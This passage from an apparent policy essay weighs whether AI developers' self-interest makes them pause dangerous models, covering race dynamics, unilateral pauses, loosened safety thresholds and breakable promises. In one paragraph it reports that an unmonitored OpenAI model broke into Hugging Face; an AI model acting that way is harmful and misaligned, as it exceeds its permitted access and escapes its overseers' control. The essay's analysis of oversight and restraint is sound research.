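Events in 2026 somewhat favour Fudenberg and Koh's view. Tan predicted that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was far milder than a disaster, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for weeks. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, OpenAI announced a similar step within hours. But neither company left the race, so Tan may still be right about that larger decision.

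### The case for trusting developers at the extreme

On the most favourable view, a developer's interest in restraint grows with the danger. In the example, its expected loss rises tenfold as the risk goes from 0.5% to 5%, while its gain stays the same. If so, late reports and loosened thresholds occurred when the risk was too low to give a selfish developer much reason to be careful, and they are poor evidence of how it would behave at higher risk.

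Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* about two rival states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. They assume a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

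The result applies only partly to companies. A state would bear far more of the loss from a catastrophe than a company would, so it has more reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level, as the leading American developers are.

OpenAI's slowdown over Astra and Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview are the best real examples of developers holding back. Both companies had unusually strong evidence of danger when they did so, and neither waited for a catastrophe.

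But the price was fairly low. If the Mythos restriction cost Anthropic half a billion dollars in sales, a company with $1 trillion to lose would find it worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points. So even a modest fear of catastrophe is enough to explain the restriction. The case doesn't show what Anthropic would do with $8 billion at stake.

Both companies also delayed their models rather than cancelling them, and a delay can be in a developer's financial interest even when cancellation is not. If the developer facing a 0.5% risk could cut it to 0.3% by spending a month on safeguards, at a cost of $1 billion, it would avoid $2 billion in expected loss. It would therefore wait, but it would never cancel the model. Self-interest may produce many short delays but never a long pause.

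Competition makes even short delays harder to accept. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. Each accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard, a running total of the risk, by enough. If the companies cared only about getting their profits sooner, and each counted a third of the hazard, the required reduction would be 0.75 percentage points. The contest for commercial leadership raises it to 8.3 points.

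These figures illustrate how the incentives work but do not measure how real companies behave. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at a speed chosen beforehand. The model therefore assumes that companies would race at such odds, so it cannot be evidence that they would.

### Would one company's pause achieve anything?

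In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single developer would achieve little, according to Quartz, because it would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation the world needs. The company wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. It also warned that the incentive to cheat quietly would be enormous, because whoever carried on could take the lead.

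In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks that the company understated the difficulty of a global pause. He notes that its analysis never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause could not happen without China. He adds that a pause could not be enforced without control over the supply of AI chips.

Karnofsky opposes a unilateral pause mainly because of how others would react. He expected a pause in the political climate of early 2026 to make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company in the lead can most credibly propose a halt, just as a winning player can most credibly offer a draw. He also doubts that all the leading companies want mutual restraint, since some close behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

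Still, Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and he has described them in a private document. He does not want the company to commit to these conditions in advance, because they depend on the politics of the time and on whether the evidence would persuade others. This may be wise, but outsiders cannot hold a company to conditions they have not seen.

A pause may also gain less time than it appears to. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a long, enforced global pause, including limits on making some computing hardware, could reduce the risk significantly. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects if chip production continued. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research delays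 its finish by only about four months, from 18 months to 22, because its total computing power keeps growing. If one of the model's three companies slows to the common pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace.

Critics reply that developers partly create the conditions they complain about. I.M.J. McInnis, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that AI companies could help build political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei partly did this in his autumn essays, where he asked for a slower pace but not a halt.

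OpenAI's slowdown in August is a weak test of these predictions. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI did slow down, partly under such a policy, and released Astra weeks later without obvious damage to its standing, though it complained afterwards of a competitive disadvantage. But a few weeks may not count as significant, and a year-long pause would be much harder to survive, so Karnofsky could still be right about the kind of pause the old promises implied.

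### Danger that is uncertain and arrives by degrees

The simple calculation also assumes that the developer knows the odds. Suppose it thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that its model adds 0.1% to the risk and a one-in-ten chance that it adds 5%. The average is 0.59%, which is below the stopping point, so the developer goes ahead, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that it would stop if it knew the true risk.

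Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high, and he expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it. This weakens the comparison with a red line, because a developer may cross into serious danger without any test result that its own leaders, let alone its rivals, would consider decisive.

Small steps have a similar effect. If a developer releases ten models and each adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, it goes ahead every time, and the total chance comes to about 4.9%. It would have refused to release a single model that carried nearly the same risk. The ten releases still make sense for the company, which collects $80 billion from them and expects to lose about $49 billion, but society's expected loss is about $4.9 trillion. Mowshowitz recounts that when Anthropic gave up its fixed thresholds,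 Chris Painter of METR feared this kind of "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### Developers as judges of their own danger

A developer acts on its own estimate of the danger, which can be badly wrong. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. In the example, a developer that underestimates a 5% risk by a factor of ten puts it at 0.5% and carries on, however much it fears a catastrophe.

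Frontier AI developers may underestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews evidence that people sometimes exaggerate very small chances and sometimes round them down to zero, and that managers share the biases that lead people to neglect rare disasters. Older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to handle such risks better, but frontier AI developers are young and their industry has not yet had a catastrophe.

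Commercial pressure can also bias the estimate. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. But its models had not yet reached the point where it had to stop, and the pressure would presumably be greater if they did.

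Companies that are behind in the race may be the most dangerous. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe moves gave players higher immediate payoffs and faster progress, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe moves anyway. The experiment is only suggestive, because a setback in a game is very different from extinction. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, and self-interest should work best against that kind of risk.

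Developers can also redefine a threshold as they approach it. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework just after Astra came close to the Critical level. Anthropic changed its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Karnofsky's post, says he had repeatedly predicted this and that nearly every Anthropic employee he spoke to dismissed the idea.

A company that rewrites a safety threshold still has an interest in surviving. But a threshold requires it to stop at a particular moment, estimate the danger, and explain its answer. Without that requirement, the company may never make the estimate, and the argument that self-interest would hold at a true red line depends on the company making it.

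Embedded evaluators could correct some of these errors. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside staff inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank supervisors represent a government that can penalise the bank, while the evaluators can only report what they see. Even so, the evaluators could make it harder for a company to deceive itself.

### Are promises worth having if developers can break them?

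In the example, a breakable promise works like a modest fine. If breaking it would cost the developer $2 billion in lost trust, going ahead is worth only $6 billion, and the stopping point falls from 0.8% to 0.6%. The developer is then more careful, but still wouldn't stop at 0.5%. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, lowers the stopping point by 0.0001 percentage points.

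Mowshowitz thinks such promises were valuable as long as Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. He reads the company's account of its history as evidence that the promises improved its safety work and public policy. The promises also made the retreat easy to see, because critics could quote the sentence that Anthropic had abandoned. Karnofsky, who wanted to drop the promise to pause, agrees that companies work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal, even one that is not ironclad.

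Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is much more dismissive. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that whenever an AI company promises to do an expensive safe thing later, it reneges "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis turning down higher offers for DeepMind in favour of Google and a promised ethics board. Yudkowsky was writing before the Astra slowdown, in which OpenAI did a substantial part of what it had promised. His rule is too sweeping, but it fits the promise to pause and OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power.

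Laws have also drawn on promises that companies could break. Karnofsky says that much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing requires companies to have a safety framework. In his experience, lawmakers find it far easier to require what companies already do than something new. By the same reasoning, a promise that no company has had to carry out is hard to turn into law. He concedes that no legislature has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

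Drake Thomas of Anthropic sees an advantage in trying rules voluntarily first. If a rule turns out to be bad, as he thinks the fixed thresholds did, governments have not locked it into law.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that the promises delayed stronger rules. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the commitments as firmer than they were and using them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Karnofsky's account of the timing fits this, since he says the first such policies came when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak.

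Thomas agreed that Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgment. But he said the company had meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work, and he asked Ó hÉigeartaigh how the overstatement had made regulation less likely. Answering that would require evidence that a government dropped or softened a proposal because it trusted these promises, and neither of them produced any in the exchange.
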